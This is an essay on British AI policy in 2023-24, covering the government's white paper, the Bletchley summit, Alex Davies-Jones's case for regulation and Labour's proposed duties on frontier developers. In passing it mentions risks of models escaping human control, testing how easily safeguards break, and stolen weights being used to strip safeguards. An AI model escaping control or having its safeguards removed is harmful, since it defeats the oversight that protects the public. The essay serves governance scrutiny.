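# Alex Davies-Jones and Labour's call for binding rules on frontier AI developers

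## The white paper, the Bletchley summit and Labour's technology team

Alex Davies-Jones is the Labour MP for Pontypridd. From December 2021 to 27 November 2023 she was one of her party's shadow ministers for technology. A shadow minister scrutinises a government minister's area and speaks on it for the opposition party. During her last eight months in the job, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a plan for regulating artificial intelligence and then hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On the summit's second day Labour promised to put legal duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Peter Kyle, the shadow science and technology secretary, made that promise, which is distinct from Davies-Jones's own arguments about AI. She was a junior member of his team and left it twenty-five days later.

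The parties disagreed about whether the duties should fall on the company that builds a model or the organisation that uses it, and about whether those duties should be legally binding. The government first set out its position in March 2023.

### The white paper

A white paper is a formal statement of policy, on which a British government usually invites comment before it drafts a bill. This one, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), came out on 29 March 2023 with a foreword by Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary. The consultation ran until 21 June, according to the UK government's *AI regulation* (2023), the web page that went with it. Donelan did not intend to legislate, at least at first. She offered five principles:

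- **Safety, security and robustness.** A system should work reliably, and the people responsible for it should keep checking for risks throughout its life.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when and why an organisation is using AI and, as far as the technology allows, how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Fairness.** A system should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or distort a market.
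- **Accountability and governance.** It should be clear who answers for the system.
- **Contestability and redress.** Someone whom an AI decision harms should, where appropriate, be able to challenge it.

The principles had no legal force. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, using the powers they already had. The Information Commissioner's Office, for example, would apply them to personal data, and the Financial Conduct Authority to banks and insurers. Ministers rejected a single AI regulator because they thought it would cause "complexity and confusion" and get in the way of the specialist regulators.

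The white paper illustrates this with an invented company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, which sells software that shortlists job applicants. Such software may discriminate against groups that employers have rarely hired. Under the plan, the equality commission, the Information Commissioner and the inspectorate for employment agencies would write joint guidance, perhaps on how to check for bias and let applicants complain. The firm's legal obligations would still come from the Equality Act 2010 and data protection law. A rejected applicant would have no new grounds for a claim, because the government's approach did not include "new rights or new routes to redress at this stage".

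Ministers reserved some tasks for central government, including keeping a register of AI risks across the whole economy and checking whether the scheme was working. The white paper's box about the register gives existential risk from artificial general intelligence as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk for officials to monitor.

Some regulators had complained that they lacked the statutory basis to apply the principles. The government replied that it might later legislate to require regulators to "have due regard" to them. This is a fairly weak obligation, because a regulator could show that it had taken the principles into account and still conclude that its sector needed no action. The duty would also apply only to regulators, not to AI companies. Ministers said they would not introduce it until after an initial trial period, "when parliamentary time allows", and would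 drop the idea if the voluntary version proved good enough. Almost a year later, the UK government's *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles* (2024) still described the principles to regulators as "voluntary".

There were reasonable arguments for waiting, but most of them concerned rules for AI in general and had much less force against a rule for the handful of large companies at the top of the supply chain. AI was changing quickly, and a rigid legal definition might be out of date within a year or two. Most British digital firms employ fewer than fifty people and cannot easily pay for compliance lawyers. Ministers also relied on a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, who had warned that rushed regulation could stifle innovation.

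### Regulating the use or the developer

The white paper describes its method under the heading "Regulating the use – not the technology". Existing regulators apply rules to particular uses of AI, and not to the company that built the underlying model. There is a good argument for this. A clothing retailer can use a chatbot to sort customer complaints, and a hospital can use a similar chatbot to help with a diagnosis. A single rule for chatbots would either burden the retailer unnecessarily or fail to protect the patient.

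The argument is weaker for foundation models, which are general-purpose models that a developer trains on a vast quantity of data and other businesses adapt for their own products. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a familiar example. A flaw in the model may affect every product built on it. The hospital's regulator can tell the hospital to stop using the chatbot, but it has no obvious power to make the developer test the model before selling it.

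In its white paper, the UK government conceded that large language models were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator". It also wrote that legal responsibility ought to rest with whoever is "best able to identify, assess and mitigate AI risks". For a defect in the model itself, that will often be the developer, since a hospital using the model, for example, did not choose the training data and cannot see inside the system. Yet the government also warned that giving foundation-model developers too much responsibility "would hamper innovation", and concluded that specific action on these models would be "premature".

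Ministers did raise "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size", but only as a possibility, in a case study and a consultation question. Size would be measured by the computing power used in training, which is easier to track than data or talent. Such a rule would bind the developer whether or not anyone had yet used the model. The government's response to the consultation, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, gave a separate section to "the case for new responsibilities for developers of highly capable general-purpose AI systems".

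### What Bletchley produced

The AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023, between the white paper and that response. About 150 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society attended. On the first day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed a joint text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

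A common definition of frontier AI comes from the declaration, which describes it as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The signatories also included some narrower systems with dangerous abilities. Because the definition depends on today's most advanced models, the frontier models of November 2023 no longer qualify. It is also narrower than "foundation model", since only a handful of companies build frontier models, while an old or modest foundation model can still be used in hundreds of products.

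The countries said they were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that escape human control. They agreed that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. This placed more responsibility on developers than the white paper had, but it was still a statement of principle, and the signatories only "encouraged" developers to be transparent.

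A smaller group made a more concrete agreement on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten AI businesses, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China was not in this group. The participants agreed that frontier models should be tested for harmful capabilities before and after release, and that governments had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders carried out such tests. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the companies would "support" independent testing of their next models. The agreement contains no penalty for a company that withdraws its support, and no rule about what should happen if a model does badly. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* correctly called the deal "legally non-binding".

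Britain's own contribution was the AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that Sunak had announced it on 26 October. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three jobs: testing advanced systems, researching safety, and sharing information between companies, governments and the public. Its early tests would examine whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, how easily users could break a model's safeguards, and signs that people might lose control of it.

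There was a strong case for a public tester, because most testing of advanced models was done inside the companies that made them and nobody outside could verify the results. But ministers were explicit that the Institute was "not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. If it found that a model was dangerous, it could tell people, but what happened next would depend on the company.

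The government's position had shifted somewhat since March. It now accepted that someone other than the developer should examine a frontier model before its public release, whatever its eventual use, but it still would not make this compulsory. Sunak had said before the summit that Britain would "not rush" to regulate. At Bletchley, several participants thought that the voluntary commitments would need "a legal or regulatory footing in due course", and some wanted developers to prove a model safe before release. Binding rules for frontier developers were therefore already under discussion on the day that Kyle took up the idea for Labour.

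### Who spoke for Labour

When the white paper came out, nobody in Labour's shadow cabinet shadowed Donelan. Sunak had created her department in February 2023, moving digital policy out of the old Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Labour left the matching post empty until September, according to Times Higher Education's *Starmer picks Peter Kyle as shadow science secretary* (2023). In the meantime Lucy Powell, the shadow culture secretary, led on digital policy. She suggested making AI a "licensed" industry, like medicines or nuclear power, as the New Statesman (2023) later reported.

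Davies-Jones belonged to the same culture and digital team. TheyWorkForYou's *Alex Davies-Jones*, a page on an MP-tracking site, dates the start of her brief to 4 December 2021. The brief was then called tech, gambling and the digital economy, and she took over some of Chi Onwurah's former responsibilities, as Computer Weekly's *Labour reshuffle expands shadow ministerial team on digital technology and innovation policy* reported. In this role she closed a Commons debate on AI for the Opposition on 29 June 2023.

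Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, reorganised the team on 4 September 2023. Kyle got the new post of shadow secretary for science, innovation and technology, and Powell became shadow leader of the House of Commons. By 13 September Matt Rodda had become shadow minister for AI and intellectual property, a post that CITMA's *Labour creates new Shadow AI and IP Minister post* (2023) described as a mirror of the government's own. (CITMA is the professional body for trade mark attorneys.) Davies-Jones lost gambling and kept the rest. That autumn the team looked like this:

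| Labour politician | Brief | Opposite number in government |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Kyle | Science, innovation and technology (shadow cabinet) | Michelle Donelan |
| Matt Rodda | AI and intellectual property | Viscount Camrose |
| Alex Davies-Jones | Tech and the digital economy | Paul Scully |
| Chi Onwurah | Science, research and innovation | George Freeman |

From September, Rodda was Labour's shadow minister for AI, though in practice the brief overlapped with Davies-Jones's. An October article reposted by OpenUK (2023) said that Davies-Jones "echoed" Rodda's criticism of the white paper's slow progress and the coming summit's narrow focus. But it was Kyle who announced Labour's policy on 2 November, which included reporting, safety testing and security duties for frontier developers. Three weeks later, the New Statesman reported that Labour had still not settled its full position, including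 whether it wanted a new regulator.

On 27 November, after about twelve weeks under Kyle, Davies-Jones became shadow minister for domestic violence and safeguarding, and Chris Evans took over the technology brief. She held the new post until the 2024 general election. On 9 July, days after Labour won, she became minister for victims and for tackling violence against women and girls at the Ministry of Justice, which was not the department responsible for AI regulation.

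Her background in technology policy was mostly in online safety. She sat on a Commons sub-committee on online harms and disinformation from May 2020 to March 2022, then led Labour's scrutiny of the Online Safety Bill in the Commons. The bill became law in October 2023, about six years after ministers first considered it. It requires social media companies and similar services to protect their users, and is enforced by Ofcom, the communications regulator. The idea of a law that binds technology companies directly would therefore have been familiar to her, though it would be a guess to say her views on AI came from this work.

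She also chaired Labour Digital, a group for party members and supporters interested in technology policy. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes its mission statement, which presents technology as a remedy for low productivity and poor public services but adds that "unregulated, technology can have negative or unintended consequences". The group held a panel titled "What should AI regulation look like under a Labour Government?" at the party conference on 9 October 2023, according to Labour Digital's *Join us at Labour Conference 2023* (2023). The panel took place three weeks before the Bletchley summit, but it doesn't show how Davies-Jones herself would have answered the question. When she changed jobs in November, she kept the online safety part of the technology brief. Her Family Online Safety Institute profile, *Alex Davies-Jones MP*, says she did so because online hatred and misogyny disproportionately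 affect women.

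## Davies-Jones's case for regulation and the harms she put first

Davies-Jones argued for AI regulation in two Commons questions, one speech and three sets of remarks outside Parliament between June and October 2023. She said clearly that the government was moving too slowly and that ordinary people would suffer as a result, but she was much less clear about what a new law should require and who would have to comply.

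### What she said, June to October 2023

Her question on 14 June was mainly about jobs. She told Chloe Smith, who was covering Donelan's maternity leave, that the white paper was "already out of date" and asked how ministers would train workers in digital skills, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023). Smith replied that the government was spending £30 million on courses to bring people from disadvantaged backgrounds into AI. She added that she had seen no "substance to Labour's approach". Davies-Jones had not named any rule that Labour would introduce. Her complaint about pace was the party line, and Tech Monitor reported that Lucy Powell also called the government's approach "confused, chaotic and slow".

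She had more time to speak on 29 June, when she closed a general debate on AI for the Opposition. Matt Warman, a Conservative backbencher who had once held part of the AI brief as a minister, had secured the debate. Her speech, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), ranged from Israeli emergency services to the slow broadband in her home town. She asked whether AI would benefit people who already had wealth and power, or start-ups, patients and workers. She promised one new institution, a national body for skills, but no AI regulator.

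Her most specific criticism was about the public sector, where the white paper would place no new obligation on public bodies to be open about their use of AI. She wanted their tools to meet standards of accuracy and non-discrimination, and people to have a proper way to challenge a bad decision. She said the government's "test and learn" approach amounted to "hurt first, fix later".

Some of this probably came from a campaign briefing. Earlier that afternoon Jo Gideon, a Conservative, had made the same three points about public bodies in almost the same words, according to the full transcript in StreetGuide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). That month about thirty civil society groups had backed a statement with similar demands, Public Law Project's *Key principles for an alternative AI white paper* (2023). The groups wanted the law to require public bodies to tell people when an automated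 system had helped to decide their case, list the system on a public register and publish a risk assessment. They also wanted a specialist regulator and a ban on some uses. Davies-Jones took up the groups' complaints, but she did not ask for the regulator or the ban. The overlap is a reason not to read too much of her own thinking into the wording, but it does not weaken the argument.

On 18 July the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies data and AI, published a report criticising the government's plans. Davies-Jones responded in PoliticsHome's *Government Warned Against Allowing Big Tech Firms To "Dictate" AI Policy*. She feared the coming summit would be "just the big players dictating" rules in their own favour, and said researchers, academics and civil society should be there. She wanted "some sort of regulation put in place urgently", citing the harms of deepfakes,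 fraud, scams, threats to democracy and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The next day she asked Smith about criminals who clone people's voices.

By October she had turned to criticising the summit. At an event during Labour's conference in Liverpool, she said it had "lost its way a little bit", according to UKTN's *Labour slams ‘tech bro’ Sunak’s approach to AI*. She thought Sunak should worry less about AI "blowing up the world" and more about jobs, data privacy, disinformation and bias. Rodda shared her complaint about the summit's focus but wanted more attention to AI's economic potential.

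About two weeks later, in PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit*, she complained that the government had told Labour nothing about its plans. She was relying on contacts in technology companies, universities and civil society, some of whom expected a "damp squib" with patchy attendance. The signatures on the Bletchley declaration the following week showed that they were too pessimistic. But Kyle confirmed that nobody on Labour's front bench had been invited. Davies-Jones does not propose a rule for the companies that build frontier models in either October report.

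### Her argument and the replies to it

She never set the argument out formally, but it has roughly this shape:

1. AI is already harming people.
2. Existing law does not protect them well enough.
3. The government's consultation is slower than the technology.
4. AI companies should not write their own rules.

So the government should regulate soon. This conclusion does not specify whom to regulate. Someone could accept all four premises and want a law that covers police forces and benefits offices but places no duties on the companies that build models.

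Nobody in the June debate really denied that AI can cause serious harm. Gideon described a Dutch tax authority that used an AI tool to look for childcare benefit fraud. The tool made mistakes, innocent families faced financial ruin, and the authorities took thousands of children into state custody. Officials told the victims that they could not access the algorithm's inputs, so nobody could establish how it had reached its decisions.

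Warman replied that the more alarming headlines are mostly about "using AI for old crimes", only much more effectively. He also thought public services had more to lose by avoiding AI than by adopting it. Both points may be true, but they concern how Parliament should respond to the harm, which he accepted exists.

Davies-Jones's own statistic was weaker than Gideon's example. She told Smith that one person in four had experienced a voice scam or knew someone who had. The figure came from McAfee, which sells security software, and it is a poor measure of how many victims there were, because one victim may have dozens of acquaintances who could also answer yes.

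The ministers had a better case on the second premise. An employer who discriminates is breaking the law with or without AI, and Warman did not want Parliament to "waste time reinventing the wheel". He accepted that technology sometimes opens a loophole. For example, voyeurism was already illegal, but MPs still had to legislate separately against upskirting.

The Ada Lovelace report was useful because it went beyond asking whether a law existed. For Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the law firm AWO worked through three invented cases and asked what would happen to the person at the other end:

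| Use of AI | Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Could the person discover and prove it? | Could they realistically get redress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing shifts at work | Unlikely | Low to medium chance | Impractical |
| Analysing biometric data for a mortgage | Medium chance | Poor chance | Yes, through a free ombudsman |
| A government chatbot advising benefit claimants | Very unlikely | Poor chance | Yes, through complaints and appeals |

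The mortgage case is the most favourable to the government, since finance has a strong regulator and a free complaints service. Even there, the applicant would struggle to find out that anything had gone wrong. Alex Lawrence-Archer, a lawyer who contributed to the report, told PoliticsHome that "something merely being technically unlawful" does not protect people effectively. Three hypothetical cases can't show how common such failures are, and AWO assumed that Parliament would pass a pending bill that loosened data protection. Still, I don't think Smith's reply that offences already existed answers these cases. The premise holds if it means that people often cannot use the law they have.

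Paul Scully, the minister who answered the June debate, called Davies-Jones's speech "word soup". He then gave a reasonable reply to her charge that the white paper was out of date, though she had not pointed to any outdated passage. He said its principles describe outcomes such as fairness, not particular technologies, so they can apply to systems that nobody has built yet.

Even flexible principles can arrive too late. Davies-Jones complained of consultations and road maps lasting up to two years, and the Ada Lovelace Institute expected the first version of the scheme to take at least a year to get running. On 19 July Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, warned Smith that the next King's Speech would be the last chance until 2025 to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. Smith could not promise a bill, according to Parallel Parliament's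 *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023) for that day. Yet three weeks earlier Clark had himself warned against "knee-jerk regulatory responses" that other countries would not follow.

A more sophisticated defence of waiting comes from the economist Gans (2024), who analysed what happens when regulators can learn about AI's harms only by watching people use it. Under that condition, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner, and the argument is stronger if society can reverse the adoption. This reasoning is close to a defence of "hurt first, fix later". It applies poorly to the Dutch families, whose losses nobody could simply reverse. It also depends on regulators being able to see the harm, which Davies-Jones's transparency duty was meant to make possible. A government that intends to test and learn therefore has more reason than most to make public bodies disclose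 what they are testing.

The dispute has continued since. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) favours regulators who keep learning and adjusting, rather than one-off rules, while *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that vague calls for more evidence can "stymie policy action". A law could address both concerns by establishing the power to demand information and leaving the technical standards to a regulator.

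Officials had spoken to more than 130 organisations, and Scully defended the plan by saying that developers, business users and funders had praised its flexibility. Their praise somewhat supports Davies-Jones's case, since companies may welcome a rule because it requires little of them. Robert Buckland, a Conservative former justice secretary, shared her concern that ministers would talk only to the larger firms.

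"Dictating" was too strong a word, though. Officials had to talk to the companies because much of the expertise was there, as Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged while warning against relying on it. The government was also putting £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, partly to develop its own expertise. Excluding companies from the discussions would not by itself produce rules that restrain them, since badly designed regulation could, as the Institute cautioned, entrench the firms that were already dominant.

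### The question about foundation models

One passage in the June speech comes close to Labour's later policy. Davies-Jones said that ministers could act "right now" in several ways, including "addressing growing calls for regulation" of foundation models. She said that AI systems "are not built from nothing" and asked what assessment the minister had made "of the merits of regulating those models now".

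Davies-Jones asked about an assessment, so Scully could have answered fully by saying that officials had looked at the idea and rejected it, but he did not respond to the question. "Addressing" a call for regulation is also weaker than agreeing with it. The context suggests that she was sympathetic, because she listed the subject among steps the government could already be taking and said that start-ups needed clarity before they built products for the public. But she did not say that Labour would regulate the models, and she did not mention testing, reporting or any other duty.

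Three weeks later, the Ada Lovelace report supplied the reasoning that her speech had left out. It said that existing regulators struggle to reach developers, and it also pointed to a burden on smaller firms. When the company that trains a model escapes responsibility for a fault, the legal and financial risk tends to pass to the businesses that build on the model or use it. Britain is stronger in applications than in models, so many of those smaller firms would be British. Regulating developers could therefore have helped the start-ups that Davies-Jones was worried about.

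The Institute recommended requiring foundation-model developers to report and considering new powers for regulators to set safety requirements before products are used. Davies-Jones welcomed regulation in general when she spoke about the report, but PoliticsHome does not quote her backing either proposal.

### Which rule would stop a voice-clone scam?

The scam she raised on 19 July shows why it matters whom a rule applies to. She asked what Smith was doing "right now" about criminals who clone voices to get money over the phone. She said some websites sold subscriptions for as little as 76p a month. Smith pointed to the white paper's regulators, the Online Safety Bill and existing criminal offences.

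Suppose a criminal copies a woman's voice from a video she posted, then uses it to ring her father and beg for money. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) sorts AI rules by the part of the supply chain they apply to, including model developers, companies that deploy applications, and end users. Regulators could intervene at any of these points.

The end user here is the fraudster, and tricking the father out of his savings is already a crime, whether or not the caller uses AI. Warman's remark about old crimes is therefore right in this case. But the fraudster may be abroad and hard to catch, and can afford many failed calls at 76p a month.

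A duty on the website would probably prevent more scams. The law could require it to check that the woman had agreed to the copying and to record who paid for it. Clark had raised a similar idea in June. He said banks must "know your customer" and cannot excuse themselves by saying they had no reason to suspect money laundering. He asked whether AI developers and licensors should carry a similar responsibility, but did not answer. A foreign website might ignore such a duty, and a criminal with some technical skill could run a downloadable model without using a website.

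The developer could test how easily the model imitates a stranger's voice and restrict that ability before release. That one restriction would protect people from every website built on the model. But copying a voice has legitimate uses. Warman mentioned a radio presenter who had reportedly trained an AI version of herself to cover her holidays, and the developer can't tell from the audio alone whether customers are copying their own voice or someone else's. Warman also suggested watermarking videos with signals that identify them as AI-generated. On a phone call, a watermark would help only if the father's phone or network checked for it.

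So the best single rule against this scam is one on the service that sells the voice clone. Smith's answer did not include such a rule. She said that officials were preparing Ofcom for its duties under the Online Safety Bill, but a law aimed mainly at social media does little to protect people from scam calls. Labour's eventual pledge would not have covered the service either unless the cloning model came from a frontier developer, and a small specialist firm could build such a model.

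### Immediate and existential risks

In June, Davies-Jones acknowledged existential risks (threats to the survival of humanity) when she said that concerns "from the immediate to the existential" needed careful handling. In October she put the immediate threats first. Late that month, she told PoliticsHome that the issues before the summit "shouldn't be party political".

These positions can be reconciled, since she could believe that both kinds of risk were real, think one more urgent, and still want the parties to work together on both. Also, PoliticsHome wrote that she meant existential risks in particular, but the examples in her own quoted words were national security, democracy, jobs and education. She had not adopted the view of Sunak, who said that week that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

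Her ranking fits less well with her objection to "hurt first, fix later". If it is wrong to wait for people to suffer before acting, it is worse to wait when the damage may be impossible to repair. A regulator can compensate someone whom a biased recruitment tool rejected, but it can do little after a model has helped someone release a dangerous pathogen. To rank irreversible harms lower, she needed to argue that they were very unlikely, or a long way off, or that ministers were neglecting present victims because of them. UKTN quotes her saying only that the other threats were "facing us today".

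In June, Clark had called much of the talk of catastrophe speculative and "in advance of any known pathway". That was a reasonable view of extinction, but the summit's agenda also included cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a model could make those easier without anything like AI "blowing up the world".

The Ada Lovelace Institute thought that the two camps needed much the same thing from government, above all regulators who could look "upstream" at developers. This view has merit, since an inspector with access to a model before release can check it both for racial bias and for help with weapons. But a benefit claimant whose payments have been stopped also needs an explanation and a way to appeal, which laboratory tests cannot provide. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* makes a similar objection to American plans for testing frontier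 models, and calls for oversight "along the entire chain of AI development and deployment". Davies-Jones's duties on public bodies would have covered deployment, including cases like the claimant's, whereas the pledge that Kyle announced a few days after her last interview was about developers.

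## What Labour proposed to require of frontier developers

Labour first proposed stricter controls on AI developers than those it pledged going into the 2024 election. In early June 2023 Lucy Powell, then Davies-Jones's senior, told the Guardian that her main worry was the lack of any rules for large language models. She cited medicines and nuclear power as examples and called for a system in which "you have to have a license in order to build these models", Fox News reported.

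### From a licence to a statutory code

A licence is a strong form of control because a company needs permission before it can act. A drug firm, for example, can't sell a new medicine in Britain until a regulator approves it. Powell thought that an arm's-length body, a public body that ministers don't run from day to day, could do the same for AI. When a BBC interviewer asked how the scheme would work, she replied "I don't have all the answers to that regulatory framework", according to Hardman's *Labour’s AI attack strategy comes unstuck*. She would have asked a group of people to draw up the rules quickly.

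Kyle's announcement on 2 November was more definite but less demanding. LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023) reports that frontier developers would have to notify the government before training models above a certain level of capability and carry out safety tests under independent oversight. Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* adds a third requirement, tough information security. Kyle did not say that developers would need permission to train these models.

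Licensing still came up later that month, when an industry source told the New Statesman that Labour frontbenchers had discussed it. The source warned that it would need a "tiered approach" to avoid putting smaller firms at a disadvantage.

Kyle gave the policy a new name on 4 February 2024, when he told the BBC, "We will move from a voluntary code to a statutory code." Computing reported the remarks in *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data*. The voluntary code was the set of testing commitments that companies had made at Bletchley. Kyle also added a duty for developers to hand over test results. He said that politicians had acted too late on social media and should get ahead of AI.

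By 12 June, three weeks before the election, Kyle was presenting the plan as modest. He told London Tech Week that Labour would "legislate the standards that are already in the voluntary code" and did not want to disrupt it, according to Matthew Davies's *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*. The next day's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Computer Weekly reported. The manifesto didn't list any duties. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, written after the election by the lawyers Deniston, Edwards and Bond, had to rely on Kyle's February interview to suggest what the new requirements might be.

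In about a year, Labour went from proposing to require permission to proposing to enforce promises that the largest companies had already made. This was easier to defend to technology executives because their own industry had made the commitments. But Kyle's June description probably understated the policy. The Bletchley testing agreement did not require anyone to report before training a model, and Labour had not clearly dropped its proposal to require this. Hansard's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that Chris Bryant, another Labour frontbencher, repeated the proposal in the Commons on 23 May, along with requirements for testing and information security.

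### The four duties

A company that planned to train a sufficiently capable model would have to report this before training began, which would give the government some warning. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it. If the threshold were the ability to give useful help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer would have to forecast whether its next model would reach that level, and might get it wrong in good faith.

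The UK government suggested a way round this in its February 2024 reply to the white paper consultation. Officials would base the thresholds on both the computing power used in training, which a company knows in advance, and tests of capability in risky areas. They would update the thresholds as the technology changed. Labour did not say whether it would use this method or which body would receive the reports.

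**Safety tests under independent oversight.** This duty would apply to the same developers, but "independent oversight" could mean that the AI Safety Institute runs the tests, that an auditor paid by the company watches them, or that an outside expert just reads the results afterwards. The company would have much more influence over the outcome in the last two cases. Labour had not set a standard that a model had to meet or chosen a regulator, though the New Statesman mentioned the Information Commissioner's Office as an existing body that might get new powers.

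**Information security.** The most important thing to protect is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Kyle did not name a security standard or an inspector. He also did not say whether the duty would affect developers who deliberately publish their weights so that others can build on them. The Conservative government, by contrast, was asking whether some capabilities should "trigger controls on open release".

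**Sharing test results.** Under the February version, companies would have to give the government their test data and "tell us what they are testing for". Kyle said the results would help the AI Safety Institute reassure the public. Test results are useful, but they are a poor substitute for access to the model, because the company decides which tests to run. The Institute already had some access through the voluntary commitments, and would have needed to keep it. The duty was also narrower than some people in the industry wanted. Victor Botev, of the start-up iris.AI, complained to Computing that nobody knew what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, but Kyle's proposal covered test data, not training data.

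Labour announced no penalty for breaking these duties, and no power to stop a company from releasing a model. Andrew Griffith, the Conservative science minister, said Labour did "not have a plan", according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*. In May 2024 another minister, Saqib Bhatti, told Bryant that Labour could not say what it would legislate for. Bryant, who had just listed the duties, retorted, "You should have listened." Bhatti then made the fairer complaint that the proposals lacked "robust detail".

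Kyle promised an AI strategy in March 2024 that might have given more detail. He said it would look at how businesses and public services adopted AI, according to UKTN's *Labour to publish AI strategy and revamp tech regulation, says Peter Kyle* (2024), so it might not have set a threshold or a penalty. The strategy had still not appeared after the Seoul summit in late May, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*.

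### Rodda's two test cases

Matt Rodda made the best practical argument for the pledge on 9 November 2023, when Michelle Donelan reported to the Commons on the Bletchley summit. He asked how the government would compel a new company with advanced models to join the voluntary scheme, and what would happen if a company no longer wanted to co-operate. Donelan praised the testing agreement but answered neither question, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023).

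Suppose a well-funded start-up that did not attend the Bletchley summit and has made no commitments trains a frontier model in 2025. Under the voluntary scheme, ministers can ask it to let the AI Safety Institute test the model, and it can refuse. A regulator might step in once a bank or hospital used the model, but no one could require a test before release. Donelan's department accepted part of this point three months later, when it wrote that voluntary governance would be "much harder" if more firms built such models.

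Labour's proposed duties would require the start-up to report as soon as it planned to train a model above the threshold, whether or not it had signed any agreement. Kyle had this case in mind in June 2024, when he said that new entrants would know there was "a legislative foundation". A start-up that didn't report would be breaking the law, but officials might not learn of the model until its release. They could ask cloud-computing firms to report very large training runs, but Labour did not propose this. If the start-up were in California, Britain would also need a way to enforce the law against it, perhaps by making compliance a condition of selling the model in Britain.

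If the Institute's testers found that they could easily break the safeguards on a model from a company that had signed up, the company could withhold its next model from them. Under the voluntary scheme, it would suffer only some embarrassment.

Oliver Ritchie, who co-wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, argues for a frontier AI regulator. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, he points out that companies currently get a useful free service from the Institute. But if its testers warn a company about a new risk, the warning could later help someone sue the company for negligence. Companies may therefore become less willing to share their models as those models become more dangerous.

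Labour's duties would make the company's refusal to test illegal. Whether the company then changed its mind would depend on the penalty, which Labour did not specify. A fine of £1 million would do little to deter a firm that spends hundreds of millions on training. Ritchie also takes seriously the objection that regulation could make companies less open with the Institute, for fear that a regulator might use their disclosures against them. He would keep the Institute and the regulator separate and limit what they could tell each other. Kyle wanted to put the Institute on a "statutory footing", but did not say whether it would enforce the law as well as test models.

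A company could meet all of these duties and still release a model that it knew helped people to make weapons. It would have to report its plans, protect the weights, test the model under supervision and send the results to the Institute, but nothing in Labour's announcements would have allowed anyone to block the release. Powell's proposal to license developers would have provided that power.

The voluntary commitments already went further on this point. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would define in advance. If Kyle meant to write the Seoul promises into law, his code might have prohibited some releases. But in June he spoke only of "the voluntary code", and the one duty he mentioned was to release safety data.

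### The case for waiting

A week before the summit, in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak gave his reasons for not legislating. He called it "a point of principle" to encourage innovation, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". He wanted to build expertise inside government first. But he also said that competition pushed developers to work quickly and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". By the end of the summit he had acknowledged that binding requirements would "likely be necessary", according to Cooley's *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023).

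Donelan also told Rodda that a law would take about a year to pass, while the next models would arrive within six months. This is a good reason to have made the voluntary agreement, but not to delay a bill. The companies could have kept their promises while Parliament debated it, and starting later would only delay the law further. In PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute also said legislation would take a year or longer, but concluded that "we shouldn't be waiting for companies to stop cooperating".

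The argument from ignorance is stronger. Donelan warned against a "snapshot in time" law, and a statute that prescribed particular safety tests in 2023 could well have been out of date by 2025. The argument would have been especially strong against Powell's licence, because a licensing body has to know which models to refuse. It is much weaker against a duty to report training plans and share test results. Parliament does not need to know what a model will do before requiring its developer to disclose that it is being built, and the reports would supply some of the understanding Donelan wanted.

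Rodda replied that the stakes were too high to leave his questions open, and that the public would be confused to hear a prime minister warn of grave dangers he was in no hurry to regulate. He also noted that the King's Speech two days earlier had included a bill on London's pedicabs but none on frontier AI. This was a weak argument, since Donelan had not blamed a lack of parliamentary time.

Greg Clark, the Conservative committee chair, also pressed Donelan, but for the "due regard" bill he had raised in July, which would have put no duty on frontier developers. He feared that without it, other countries would set the rules. By February 2024 he was less worried, and told PoliticsHome that ministers should speed up only if companies defied the regulators or a gap appeared in the regulators' powers.

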